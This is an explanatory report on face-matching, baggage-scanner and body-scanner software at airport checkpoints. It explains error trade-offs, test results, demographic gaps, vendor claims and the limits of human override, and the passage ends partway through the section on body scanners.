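# Biometric and AI Threat Screening at Airport Checkpoints: False Positives and Decisions Without Human Override

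## What is decided at an airport checkpoint, and which decisions do machines make?

Airport security screening checks travellers and their cabin bags before they reach the departure gates, to keep weapons, explosives and people who intend harm off aircraft. For decades it relied on metal detectors and on staff who interpreted X-ray images and compared faces with passport photographs. Software now does part of that work. It matches faces to documents, marks suspicious shapes and materials in scanner images, and sorts travellers by risk before they leave home.

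Airport screening systems make mistakes, and because very few travellers carry a bomb or someone else's passport, nearly everyone the systems flag is harmless. The usual safeguard is a person who can overrule the machine. In practice that person often has little chance to do so, which has led to a proposal to let the machine's decision stand without human review. Whether this is sensible depends largely on the decision, because a checkpoint involves several decisions and the machine's role differs in each.

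### One traveller, step by step

For a woman flying from Houston to Chicago, screening starts when she buys her ticket. The airline sends her name to the authorities, who compare it with several databases. *Novel Concept for the Security Architecture of Airports Involving Holistic Interpretation* (Milbredt, Popa and Doenitz, German Aerospace Center) rates this data transfer as highly automated, though its ratings describe equipment on the market, which is not always what an airport has installed. The comparison gives each traveller a status. Most get the ordinary check, some get a lighter or heavier one, and a very few are barred from flying. Officers at the checkpoint receive the status but not the reasons for it.

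At a US airport checkpoint, a traveller first hands her driving licence to an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), who puts it into a scanner. According to TSA, the scanner helps the officer establish that the licence is genuine, that she has a flight, and what her vetting status is. If she agrees, a camera takes her picture and software compares it with the photograph on the licence. This is verification, or 1:1 matching, which compares one live face with one claimed identity. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches for a face in a gallery of N stored faces. The software returns either a match or a non-match, and either can be wrong. If the faces do not match, the officer can take another picture, compare the traveller with her licence by eye, ask for a second document or call a supervisor. She may also decline the photograph, in which case the officer checks her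 document without face matching and, TSA says, she keeps her place in the queue. TSA does not photograph travellers under 18.

The officer then directs her to a lane for standard screening, enhanced screening, or PreCheck, a lighter procedure for people the agency has already vetted. The identity check links the result of the earlier vetting to the person at the checkpoint, but it does not detect weapons. An impostor who passes it also gets the other person's screening status.

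The passenger's bag goes into a scanner. Older machines take a flat X-ray picture, while newer ones use computed tomography (CT), as hospitals do, to build a three-dimensional image that a screener can rotate. Two types of software may then analyse the image. An explosives detection system marks material that could be explosive, based on properties such as density. Prohibited-item detection recognises guns, knives and similar objects, mainly by shape. It can also be used to screen airport workers, which is the example given in *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook for American airports.

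In both cases the output is typically a frame around part of the image. The rules of the airport or country determine what happens next. Some allow on-screen alarm resolution, in which a screener examines the marked area and may cancel the alarm, for example because the suspicious block is clearly a piece of cheese. Others require a search of every marked bag, whatever the screener thinks. Screeners commonly look at the unmarked bags too, since software that recognises explosives may not recognise a knife.

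While the bag is in the scanner, the woman walks through a metal detector or stands in a body scanner. The common type of body scanner sends out weak radio waves, and software examines the reflections for objects under her clothes. Early models showed an officer an image of the traveller's body. After privacy objections, the United States and Europe switched to a generic outline, on which the software draws a box wherever it detects something. The officer does not interpret the scan and pats down whatever area is marked, such as the left hip.

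Any of these flags can lead to a secondary search, which may be a pat-down, an opened bag or a trace test. In a trace test, an officer swabs the traveller's hands or belongings and puts the swab into a device that reports residues of explosives. The device can also raise a false alarm, which lengthens the search and usually brings in a supervisor. Secondary search is the most manual part of the sequence (Milbredt and colleagues rate its automation as low), and it lets an officer handle an object that the software could only measure. The traveller goes on to the flight if the object turns out to be a belt buckle, but the police come if it is a gun.

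Few airports have the newest equipment at every step. The National Academies' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Airport Industry* (2026) describes most airports, including many smaller ones, as still reliant on traditional systems. Airports run the checks in much the same order but differ widely in how much of the work software does.

Border control, which travellers tend to confuse with security screening, is a separate process that determines whether a person may enter or leave a country. Many airports do this with gates that have a face scanner and an automatic door. Milbredt and colleagues rate these gates as highly but not fully automated, because an officer must be present.

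### Two errors and one dial

A screening system produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a harmless person or bag. It produces a false negative, or miss, when it passes a real threat or an impostor. The hit rate is the share of real threats it flags, so a system with a hit rate of 80% misses one threat in five.

Most of this software computes a score first, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system switches between yes and no. Suppose that 1,000 bags go through a scanner and 20 of them hold a threat. (These numbers are invented, and 20 is far too high for a real airport, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) The software gives each bag a score from 0 to 100 and flags every bag that reaches the threshold.

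| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed (false negatives) | Harmless bags flagged (false positives) | Harmless bags passed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 1 | 196 | 784 | 95% |
| 50 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 882 | 80% |
| 70 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 931 | 60% |

All three rows use the same software. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 catches three more threats but sends 98 more harmless bags to the search table. Raising it from 50 to 70 spares 49 travellers a search but lets four more threats through. A better scanner could reduce both kinds of error, but with a given scanner, reducing one increases the other. No threshold eliminates both, because some harmless things look very much like dangerous ones in a scan and so their scores overlap.

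The machine's decision is therefore partly a decision by people. A regulator, a manufacturer or an airport set the threshold, perhaps years earlier, and thereby chose how many harmless travellers to stop for each additional threat caught. The officer on duty normally has no say in that choice.

Thresholds work the other way in face matching. A high score means that two pictures resemble each other, and the system flags a traveller whose score is too low, so a higher threshold stops more impostors but also more honest people with old photographs. Engineers who work on face matching often use "false positive" to mean that the software has declared two different people to be the same. At a document check, that error lets an impostor through, so for security purposes it is a miss. The plainer terms are "false match", when the software declares two people to be one, and "false non-match", when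 it declares one person to be two.

### Three ways for a machine to act alone

In on-screen alarm resolution, a person makes the decision, using the machine's output as advice. Without that person, the machine's role depends on what its output triggers.

The mildest case is automated referral, in which every alarm leads to a secondary search that no image screener can cancel. Body scanners already work more or less this way. The operator sees only a box on an outline of a body, with no image to check it against, so a pat-down follows. Under the same rule for cabin bags, a screener who recognised a flagged item as cheese would still have to send the bag to be searched. Researchers call this arrangement "automated decision", although a person still carries out the search and decides what to do about the result.

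Automated clearance means that a machine lets a person or a bag through without a human looking. The biometric gates that CLEAR began to introduce with TSA in 2025 come close to this for the identity check. Biometric Update's *TSA ushers in automated security checkpoints with Clear biometric gate partnership* describes them as a replacement for the podium. A camera takes the traveller's picture, software compares it with her identification and boarding pass, and if they match, TSA authorises the gate to open. CLEAR says in Axios' *CLEAR, TSA to test biometric "eGates" at major airports* (2025) that the whole process takes three to six seconds and that membership typically costs $209 a year. The woman from Houston could use one, because Houston Airports' *New eGate technology speeds screening for travelers at IAH and HOU* (2025) announces the gates at both of the city's main airports.

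These gates only check a traveller's identity. CLEAR told Axios that TSA keeps full operational control of them, from the vetting to the opening of the gate, and Biometric Update reports TSA's position that they automate its authority without replacing it. That may well be so, but an agency can control a gate without any officer comparing the traveller with their licence. The stronger reassurance is that members who pass the gate still undergo all the physical screening, according to the company's statement in Nextgov's *TSA, CLEAR rolling out biometric eGates at 3 U.S. airports* (2025).

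Body scanners are a less obvious example. When the body outline on the screen shows no box marking a suspect area, the traveller normally walks on without anyone having looked at an image of her. The scanner therefore clears people as well as referring them for further checks when it alarms.

In automated refusal, a machine denies passage and no human at the checkpoint can reverse the decision. The nearest existing case occurs before the checkpoint. In the United States, an airline cannot issue a boarding pass to a traveller whose details match the government's No Fly List, and neither the check-in clerk nor the officer at the podium can issue one on their own authority. Humans still play a part, because officials put the names on the list and staff elsewhere can clear a mistaken match. A face-matching gate that stayed shut, with no staff beside it or available by phone, would be a more fully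 automated refusal.

That last example also shows that the distinction between the three depends little on the software. When a gate stays shut, the traveller has been referred to an officer if there is a staffed desk beside it and refused if there isn't, even though the algorithm and threshold are the same.

An argument for one of these arrangements does not carry over to the others, because their errors harm different people and are not equally easy to correct. After a mistaken referral, the traveller loses some minutes and some privacy, but the resulting search corrects the error. A mistaken clearance does not harm the person cleared. If it does harm, it harms everybody else on the aircraft, and because no one at the checkpoint has any reason to notice the error, it can be corrected only if a later check happens to catch the same threat. A mistaken refusal harms the traveller, and no later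 step corrects it. She has to find someone with the authority to reverse it, probably in another building, while her flight leaves.

### Override, real and nominal

An override is a person's power to reverse a machine's decision. At a checkpoint, a screener may cancel an alarm, or an officer may search someone the machine passed. Automated referral removes only the power to cancel an alarm, so an officer who is suspicious of a bag the machine did not flag could still open it.

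An override is nominal when it exists on paper but staff lack the time, information or ability to use it well. A screener with a growing queue may have only a few seconds for each image. An officer may see "no match" with no indication of what did not match. An officer may also be worse than the software at comparing strangers' faces, even with unlimited time. More staff might solve the first problem and a better display the second, but the third may have no solution at a podium. Finding that an override is nominal therefore does not settle whether to repair it or drop it.

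An override can also fail more subtly through automation bias, the tendency of people to adopt a machine's answer in place of their own judgement. Holden and colleagues list this bias among the risks of AI in airport security, and they recommend keeping a human in the loop as one remedy for such risks. But having a human in the loop does not by itself prevent automation bias, because an officer who has come to agree with the machine every time is still in the loop and corrects none of its errors.

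## How does face matching decide who a traveller is, and how often is it wrong?

Face matching has the longest public record of accuracy tests of any checkpoint software, and the results are mostly very good. In US government tests, the matching software used at airports recognises more than 99 people in 100. That figure covers only one of the two errors that face matching can make. Which error matters depends on what the software compares a face with.

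### From a face to an answer

When the woman from Houston looks into the camera, software first finds her face in the picture and crops it out. An algorithm then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. In *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, describes how developers build such algorithms. They feed in a very large set of paired photographs, each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the software adjusts its calculations until it sorts the pairs well enough. Developers don't have to specify which facial features it should measure. Two photographs of the same woman, with and without glasses, should then produce similar templates, while photographs of two different women should not.

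Real templates are much longer, but suppose one had only three numbers. In this invented example, the photograph on the woman's licence gives 20, 90 and 40, her live picture gives 25, 85 and 40, and a stranger's face gives 80, 15 and 60. The numbers in her two lists are close, so they get a high similarity score. The stranger's numbers are much further from those of the licence photograph, so they get a low score. If a score exceeds the threshold, the software reports a match.

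IDEMIA, the French company that makes TSA's document readers, does not disclose its training photographs or the details of its algorithm, even to the government. But the government sets the threshold, a choice PCLOB calls a "discretionary policy decision".

Face matching can fail before the software compares any faces. The light may be poor, the licence may be worn, or the traveller may be wearing sunglasses. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, report from visits to airports in June 2019 that some boarding-gate cameras failed to take a photograph, and others took one only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. If the software searches a gallery of photographs, the traveller's may be missing because of a typing error in the booking or a recent name change. The traveller cannot tell these failures from a real mismatch, because in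 each case an officer checks her by eye.

### Which mistake hurts whom

In verification, the error that harms an honest traveller is a false non-match. A watchlist search compares her with a gallery of people the authorities are looking for, so there the harm comes from a false match, which makes her a suspect. An intermediate task is to search for a traveller in a gallery of people who are supposed to be there, such as today's passengers. This harms honest travellers in much the same way as verification does, by failing to recognise them.

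| Task | Error that hurts an honest traveller | Error that helps someone with bad intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Compare her with her own document (1:1) | False non-match | False match with the owner of a borrowed or stolen document |
| Find her among today's expected travellers (1:N) | False non-match, or occasionally a match with another passenger | False match with anybody in the gallery |
| Look for her on a watchlist (1:N) | False match with a suspect | False non-match, so that a suspect passes unnoticed |

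Grother and colleagues point out that when the software boards one traveller under another passenger's name, that passenger may also fail to match when she arrives later.

The watchlist row is hypothetical for American checkpoints because TSA's face matching, unlike its vetting of names, isn't connected to the Terrorist Watchlist. Beth Williams, a member of the oversight board, thinks many travellers probably don't know this. In a separate statement to PCLOB, she recommends that TSA explore the benefits and risks of comparing travellers' faces against the watchlist, so it is worth working out the numbers before anyone builds such a system.

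### Why a longer list produces more false matches

The false match rate (FMR) is the chance that the software declares a match when it compares a traveller's face with one other person's. The chance that it correctly declares no match is 1 − FMR.

A search of a gallery repeats this comparison N times. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance that the software gets all of them right is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case the traveller matches at least one stranger, so

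chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, tests 1:1 systems, it sets the threshold to give a false match rate of one in a million. At that rate, the formula gives 0.04% for a gallery of 400 people, about one full aircraft, and about 1% for a watchlist of 10,000. If the software compared 2.5 million travellers a day with that watchlist, it would mistake about 25,000 of them for a suspect, even if no suspect flew. False matches would be routine despite the low rate per pair of photographs, because the software would make 25 billion comparisons a day. These numbers are illustrative and describe no existing system.

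When the result is small, it is approximately N times FMR, so a list ten times as long produces roughly ten times as many false matches. To bring the 10,000-name watchlist back down to 0.04%, its operator would need a false match rate of one in 25 million. Reaching that rate would require a higher threshold, which would leave more real suspects unrecognised.

The assumption of independence makes the software look more accurate than it is. Strangers of the same age, sex and ancestry resemble each other more than strangers picked at random, and neither software nor people can reliably tell identical twins apart. If one group of travellers has a false match rate of one in 100,000 with the faces on the watchlist, ten times the average, each of them has a 9.5% chance of a false match at each check. A frequent flyer from that group could expect to be flagged as a suspect on nearly one trip in ten,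 and perhaps more often, because any lookalike on the list is there on every trip.

### Three systems at American airports

The most common American system is the camera on the ID reader, which TSA calls CAT-2. It performs the verification described earlier on the device itself, shows the officer both photographs and the result, and deletes them after a few seconds. By April 2025 TSA had installed more than 2,100 of these readers at more than 250 airports, according to PCLOB. At current funding the last checkpoint would get its readers in fiscal year 2049, but most travellers fly from large airports that will have them much sooner.

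TSA PreCheck Touchless ID, a separate programme, performs identification. A PreCheck member who has stored her passport details with a participating airline can opt in through the airline's app and leave her documents in her bag, though she must still carry them. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) assembles a gallery for each airport and day of the people who have opted in and are due to fly. The photographs come from passports and from enrolment in government traveller programmes. At the checkpoint, a camera sends the member's picture to CBP's matching service, which searches the gallery and returns her identity. TSA and CBP delete the live picture within 24 hours.

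These galleries held a few thousand people in 2025 and could grow to tens of thousands. At the illustrative rate of one false match per million comparisons, an outsider would match somebody in 0.3% of attempts against a gallery of 3,000, and in about 3% against a gallery of 30,000. This growth would barely affect an honest member, because her own photograph is in the gallery and normally gets the highest score. It would help an outsider who is trying to pass as anyone in the gallery.

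TSA says it first tried Touchless ID in Detroit in March 2021. Four years later the system operated at ten airports. Karp's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports* counts 15 in January 2026, when TSA announced that it would add 50 more that spring. The expansion has at least begun, since Boston 25 News' *Logan Airport launches TSA PreCheck ‘touchless ID,’ letting travelers skip physical ID* describes the system in use at Logan, which was not among the 15. The planned total of 65 covers only Touchless ID, and far more airports have the camera on the ID reader.

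TSA's e-gates, which are separate from the CLEAR gates described earlier, replace the officer's podium with a booth and a barrier. What they compare varies by airport. At Charlotte, where the trial began in spring 2026, travellers scan their own ID and the software compares their face with it, while officers stay on hand, according to Cudahy (2026), in *TSA trials new security 'e-gates' at major East Coast airport*. Any PreCheck member may use those gates. TSA opened the Newark gates around the start of September 2026. Only United Airlines passengers who have joined Touchless ID may use them, and they show no document. The Points Guy's *TSA brings new 'e-gates' to Newark* names Reagan National as the third airport in the trials.

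El Diario NY's *TSA estrena un nuevo control que verifica pasajeros* (2026) reports that the gates verify a traveller in under three seconds, according to Greg Hawko, TSA's security director at Newark. By TSA's own average, they save about three seconds per passenger over an ordinary check. That is a modest gain, and the agency probably benefits more from freeing officers to work in other lanes. All the accuracy tests described below are older than these gates.

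### What the volunteer tests found

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both TSA and CBP, published an analysis of its face-matching systems in January 2025. For TSA's systems, it relied on a scenario test, in which more than 1,600 volunteers went through a mock version of the process in 2023 and 2024, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says*. The camera on the ID reader captured a usable face more than 99% of the time, and the software matched the face to the document more than 99% of the time. The check took 23 seconds on average. Volunteers who identified as Black or African American had the lowest matching rate, at 98%.

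The success rates of 99% and 98% correspond to failure rates of less than 1% and about 2%, so Black volunteers failed to match perhaps twice as often as volunteers overall. DHS nevertheless concluded that the results did not vary significantly by race. Both statements can be true because DHS had designed its tests to detect differences of 5% or more, as Petersen (2025) notes in *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*. Such a test can rule out a large gap but can't settle whether there is a gap of one percentage point. If, say, 400 of the volunteers were Black, a 2% failure rate would mean eight people and a 1% rate would mean four, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. PCLOB repeats TSA's and DHS's finding that the rates did not vary with race or skin tone, which is a stronger claim than such a test can support.

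The same DHS analysis found similar gaps in CBP's border systems. Matching succeeded for 98% of people with darker skin and more than 99% of people with lighter skin. MeriTalk also reports a gap by age at the touchless portals for Global Entry, a programme for vetted travellers arriving in the United States, where matching worked for 97% of those aged 18 to 30 and more than 99% of everyone else. A skin-tone gap in one system could be due to chance, but the gap runs in the same direction in systems from different agencies, so it is worth running a test large enough to measure it.

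In the volunteer tests of Touchless ID, the matching software was right more than 99% of the time, but the camera system captured a face only 93% of the time, because the software that checks whether a picture contains a face often failed to find one. At those rates, about 92 volunteers in 100 would get through without further help. The 99% figure excludes the capture failures, which were most of the failures a traveller would have noticed. DHS responded by adding a step for taking the photograph manually, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*.

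### What the laboratory tests found

NIST runs companies' algorithms on large collections of stored photographs instead of using volunteers and cameras, so it can measure errors far too rare to show up among 1,600 people. It usually adjusts every algorithm to the same rate of one type of error, then compares their rates of the other.

TSA's algorithms rank near the top in NIST's tests. According to PCLOB's summary of NIST's results, TSA's 1:1 algorithm has a false match rate of 0.001% or less and a false non-match rate below 1%. For the 1:N algorithm, NIST reports a false match rate of 0.3% per search and a false non-match rate between 0.07% and 4.4%. Given NIST's usual method, the 0.3% is probably a setting of the test, so it is a poor guide to how the system runs at an airport.

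The 1:1 algorithm had a false non-match rate of 0.21% for the demographic group it most often failed to recognise, close to the average of 0.19%. Its false match rates for the best and worst groups differed by about 0.1%. That was the smallest difference for any algorithm that NIST tested, but it is a hundred times the overall ceiling of 0.001%. If both figures are on the same scale, the software confuses people in at least one group with each other far more often than it confuses people in general.

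Honest members of that group would not notice their higher false match rate at a document check, but with a watchlist, officers would keep stopping them. NIST specialists have also warned about this problem in gallery searches. Grother and colleagues found higher false match rates among women and among people of certain nationalities, often East Asian, with large differences between algorithms. Grother (2024) repeated the warning in a presentation on paperless travel, describing searches of large galleries as both an opportunity and a potential hazard.

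The NIST study closest to Touchless ID simulates boarding without papers. Grother and colleagues built 567 galleries of 420 people each, one for each simulated departing flight, from photographs border officers took when those people entered the United States. They then used 29 algorithms to search the galleries with nearly 133,000 photographs from departures. They set the thresholds so that only one in 3,333 people who were not in a gallery would match anybody in it. They also searched galleries of 42,000, about the number of people who might be expected at a central security checkpoint.

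The table gives the percentage of travellers whom five of the algorithms failed to match.

| Algorithm and date of submission | 420 people, one photo each | 420 people, several photos where available | 42,000 people, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010 (February 2021) | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| IDEMIA-008 (March 2021) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| CloudWalk-HR-000 (February 2021) | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
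| NEC-003 (October 2018) | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.78 |
| NEC-000 (June 2018) | 18.85 | 15.41 | 91.97 |

With one photograph per person in the gallery, the best algorithm boarded 428 of the 567 flights without failure. With an average of six photographs per person, it boarded 545 without failure. An old photograph matters less when the gallery also holds a newer one of the same person.

The last column shows the effect of a larger gallery when the risk of a false match is held at one in 3,333 per search. By the gallery formula, the software can allow a false match in about one of 1.4 million comparisons when the gallery holds 420 people, but in only one of 140 million when it holds 42,000. The stricter threshold turns away more honest travellers. For the best algorithms, failures roughly triple or quadruple as the gallery grows a hundredfold, but stay below 1%.

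The choice of algorithm matters more than the size of the gallery. NEC, a Japanese company, supplies the matching for the CBP service that Touchless ID uses. Its failure rate fell from almost one traveller in five to about one in 78 in the four months between its two entries in the table. Grother and colleagues assumed in 2021 that the company had improved its software again since 2018. A figure for "face recognition" in general is therefore almost useless to an airport, and a contract should require the supplier to keep the software up to date.

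The real figures could be better or worse than the simulated ones. Touchless ID uses passport photographs, which are usually better than hurried pictures from a border desk. But the simulation covered only travellers whom a camera had successfully photographed, and the capture rate in the DHS tests was 93%. NIST recommends that airports run their own tests because cameras and surroundings vary.

### What happens outside the test

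PCLOB warns that laboratory and scenario tests are unlikely to predict accurately how a deployed system will perform. Test volunteers are not rushing to catch a flight, and a test can only partly imitate the conditions when a family arrives late with a sleeping child and a licence issued nine years ago. Lighting varies between terminals, and an impatient officer may send travellers to the manual check before the camera has tried a second time. At one of the boarding gates they visited in 2019, Grother and colleagues saw the camera pick up airline employees standing nearby and match them to passengers.

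Failure rates are also hard to measure when a test includes few people from a group. If 300 volunteers from one group all match successfully, the group's true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate, 300 volunteers would all match about one time in 20. If that group made up a tenth of an airport's 50,000 daily passengers, a 1% failure rate would send 50 honest people from the group to an officer each day.

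Neither kind of test is a good measure of how often determined impostors succeed. A false match rate is normally the chance that the software wrongly matches two people picked at random, perhaps of the same age and sex. Someone who borrows a passport picks a relative or a lookalike, so his chance of success is higher than the published rate by an unknown factor. If he wears a mask or heavy make-up, his success depends on separate software that detects disguises, which sometimes flags honest travellers. When the software searches a gallery, he can no longer choose which photograph it compares him with. He is then less likely to pass as a particular person, but the longer the gallery, the more likely he is to match someone in it.

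TSA can roughly count false non-matches at live checkpoints, because each one brings the traveller to an officer who examines her document, and almost all of these travellers turn out to be who they claim to be. It can't count false matches this way, because the traveller walks on once the screen shows a match. If she used her sister's passport, nobody learns of the error unless the officer notices something.

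TSA has no figures on how many impostors its systems detect and no estimate of how many they miss. PCLOB considers it very likely that face matching improves on the manual check it replaced, but without those figures, it could not determine how much security the system adds. It recommends that TSA send test impostors through working checkpoints to find out how many get past the software and how many get past the officers.

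## How do scanners decide that a bag or a body may hold a threat?

The software in baggage and body scanners can only look for things that resemble a threat. Unlike face matching, it has no reference picture to compare against, because nobody keeps a record of what a traveller's bag should contain. Many ordinary belongings resemble threats, and which ones set off an alarm depends on whether the software examines materials, shapes or the surface of a body.

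### How X-rays identify a material

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through a bag. If a beam of strength I₀ enters a block of material x centimetres thick, the strength that comes out on the other side is

I = I₀ × e^(−μx),

where μ is a number for how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. A single flat picture shows only the combined effect of μ and x, so it leaves open whether the beam met a little of one material or a lot of another.

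Scanners solve this problem by using X-rays of two energies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a block lets through 30% of the low-energy rays and 40% of the high-energy rays. A block of the same material that is twice as thick lets through 9% and 16%. The logarithm of the low-energy fraction divided by the logarithm of the high-energy fraction is about 1.31 for both blocks, because the thickness cancels out. This ratio depends on the chemical elements in the material, since heavy elements absorb low-energy rays far more strongly than high-energy ones and light elements show a smaller difference. The scanner uses the ratio to estimate the material's effective atomic number, a weighted average of the atomic numbers of its elements. Carbon has the atomic number 6 and iron has 26, so a scanner can easily distinguish sugar from steel.

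The other property is density. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and calculates how strongly each tiny cube of the bag, called a voxel, absorbs the rays. In baggage scanners generally, a look-up table turns the measurements into the false colours that a screener sees (Akcay and Breckon, 2020, *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*). Light organic materials usually appear orange, metals appear blue, and anything in between appears green.

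Explosives detection software uses the same two properties, density and effective atomic number. It compares each object with a set of signatures, which are combinations of the two values that are typical of explosives, and marks the object if it is close enough to one of them. But many explosives consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, as do many foods. The *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2024, cites measurements in which the values for explosives and household materials almost overlap.

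This is why a block of cheese can set off an alarm. It is dense and organic, and the software does not identify it as food. A more precise scanner would remove some of these false alarms, but measuring density and effective atomic number more precisely does not help when a harmless material has the same values as an explosive. A trace test can still distinguish the two materials because it relies on neither property.

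### A detector from 2019, step by step

Manufacturers keep their algorithms confidential, so the clearest public accounts come from research prototypes. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) describes a prototype that Wang, Ismail and Breckon built with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.

The software in CT scanners first discards the air in the image. The rest is often one large lump, because the things in a packed bag touch each other. To separate them, the software shaves every surface until the narrow bridges between objects break, numbers the pieces, and then restores what it shaved off. It also splits a lump where X-ray absorption changes. It then calculates how likely each object is to be made of each of several materials, and flags the object if its material and density fit the current definition of a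 threat.

The team tested this on 188 baggage scans from a medical CT scanner. The bags held 446 objects made of saline, rubber or clay as stand-ins for explosives. Separating the objects without checking their material flagged 94% of the stand-ins and 56% of everything else. Adding the material check reduced the false alarm rate to 24% and lowered the hit rate by only two percentage points. With further adjustments, the prototype reached a hit rate of around 90% and a false alarm rate below 20%.

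The researchers could also specify a hit rate and let the software set its threshold to match. These are the results when saline was the only "threat".

| Hit rate requested | Hit rate achieved | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 8% |
| 80% | 78% | 10% |
| 85% | 83% | 12% |
| 90% | 85% | 17% |
| 95% | 86% | 19% |

These measured numbers show the same trade-off as the dial in the invented example of 1,000 bags. Raising the hit rate from 72% to 83% adds four percentage points to the false alarm rate. Raising it from 83% to 86% adds another seven, and the dial stops working above about 86%.

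Wang and colleagues measured false alarms per object, so their rates understate how often a whole bag would set off an alarm at a checkpoint. If each harmless object has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a bag of ten has about a 65% chance of at least one, by the same formula as for face galleries, which again assumes independence. An airport could hardly run a lane with such a detector. A published false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to objects, images or bags.

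Wang and colleagues cite two other prototypes from the same research programme. One found 95% of the target objects with a false alarm rate below 10%, and the other found 89% with a rate just under 10%. Both used a fixed definition of a threat, whereas the 2019 prototype was meant to accept a new definition without retraining. All three prototypes are old now, and none was a working airport scanner. Their results are useful mainly because they include both error rates and the test conditions, which most vendors don't report together.

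### Teaching software what a knife looks like

Guns and knives come in too many designs for anyone to write a rule that covers them all, so prohibited-item detection uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (2019) describes how Liang, Sigman and colleagues built such a system for TSA with the scanner manufacturer Rapiscan.

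The team filled suitcases, laptop bags and duffel bags with clothes, shoes and electronics, added one of about 180 weapons, tools or bottles of liquid, and scanned them. People then drew a tight box around the item in each of nearly 14,000 images and labelled it with one of four categories. Packing, scanning and labelling took more than 400 hours. The team started with a network that had already learned to pick out edges and outlines from ordinary photographs, and trained it further on the X-ray images. As in face matching, training adjusts the network's numbers until the boxes and categories it produces agree well enough with the human labels.

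The most accurate version took 0.8 seconds per scan and scored 0.94 out of 1 on average precision, which combines the share of items the network found with the share of its boxes that were correct. Scores for the four categories ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. The fastest version took 0.04 seconds per scan and scored 0.75 overall.

Neither score is a false alarm rate. The researchers had put a threat into each bag, so the share of correct boxes is very weak evidence of how the network would perform at a checkpoint, where almost no bag holds a weapon. Measuring false alarms requires many harmless bags. Smiths Detection, another manufacturer, used 100,000 harmless scans and 2,800 with threats in a similar project with Duke University, according to a presentation at ALERT, an American research centre for explosives detection.

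Airports produce scans of harmless bags all day, but scans of bags containing real weapons are expensive to obtain. Some companies therefore make synthetic ones by pasting images of weapons into scans of harmless bags. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of vendors by a Swiss research centre, warns that a network trained this way could learn to detect traces of the pasting. It would then score well on other synthetic images but badly on real bags. The survey does not establish whether this happens in practice.

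The vendors in that survey described which belongings confuse their software. A metal pen, an e-cigarette, a flat piece of metal or a metal support inside a suitcase can look like a folded knife. One company's software had mistaken heavy zips for ammunition, and another's had mistaken phones for power banks and the screws of a trolley bag for plastic lighters. The software reacts to an outline, so it can flag these belongings even when they contain nothing suspicious. Many systems also raise an alarm when part of a bag is too dense for the X-rays to show what is there, which can happen with a heavy but harmless object.

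"Shape" is a slight simplification, because Liang and colleagues trained their network on false-colour images, in which colour indicates material. But a steel pen and a steel blade have the same colour, so colour helps with only some of the confusions.

Most systems can show the type of item and a confidence score along with the box they draw around an object, but CASRA found that in most of them the type and score are off by default. There is some reason to leave out the type, because the software makes more mistakes when it has to name an object as well as find it. But the screener then has to work out whether the software flagged the object as a knife or a lighter.

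### What the companies claim

CASRA asked ten companies for their hit and false alarm rates. According to its summary, the companies claim hit rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all types of item, and false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%, with an average below 5%. In the public table of answers, only three companies give a false alarm rate, and two of those carried their answers over from a 2021 survey.

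| Company | Claimed hit rate | Claimed false alarm rate | Date of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuctech | 85–98% | Less than 5% | 2023 |
| Rapiscan | At least 80–90%, depending on the item | Less than 10% | 2021 |
| Smiths Detection | High, and at least comparable to human screeners | Less than 10% | 2021 |

Each company chose its own test items, so the rows cannot be used to rank the products, as CASRA points out. Any of the products would score higher on a set of large pistols. The EASA report gives the same ranges, but it takes them from CASRA, whose staff also wrote that report, so it is not a second measurement.

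Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence*, an article by a co-founder of the detection company Synapse Technology, reports that some algorithms have a much lower false alarm rate, as low as 0.2% on sharp objects, or roughly one to three false alarms an hour. That may be true, but it covers only one category. If a system searched for ten categories, each with a false alarm rate of 0.2% and independent of the others, it would flag about 2% of harmless bags. Explosives alarms would add to that. If, again for illustration, the rates were 5% for prohibited items and 10% for explosives, about 14.5% of harmless bags would be flagged at least once.

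*AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (March 2026), an article from the EU Global Threats programme, reported that vendors "make great claims" that have been difficult to verify independently. The study behind it found that a lack of training images still limited the systems, and it recommended clearer standards for testing them. The article gives no rates of its own. The figures from 2021 and 2023 are probably out of date because the software has likely improved since, but buyers will struggle to find public, independent figures for current products.

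### How a body scanner chooses where to put the box

The common type of body scanner uses radio waves a few millimetres long, called millimetre waves. Most of them pass through dry clothing, but they reflect off skin, largely because it contains so much water, and off many objects a person might carry. Antennas around the traveller record how strong each reflection is and how far it has travelled. A computer reconstructs a three-dimensional surface from thousands of these measurements.

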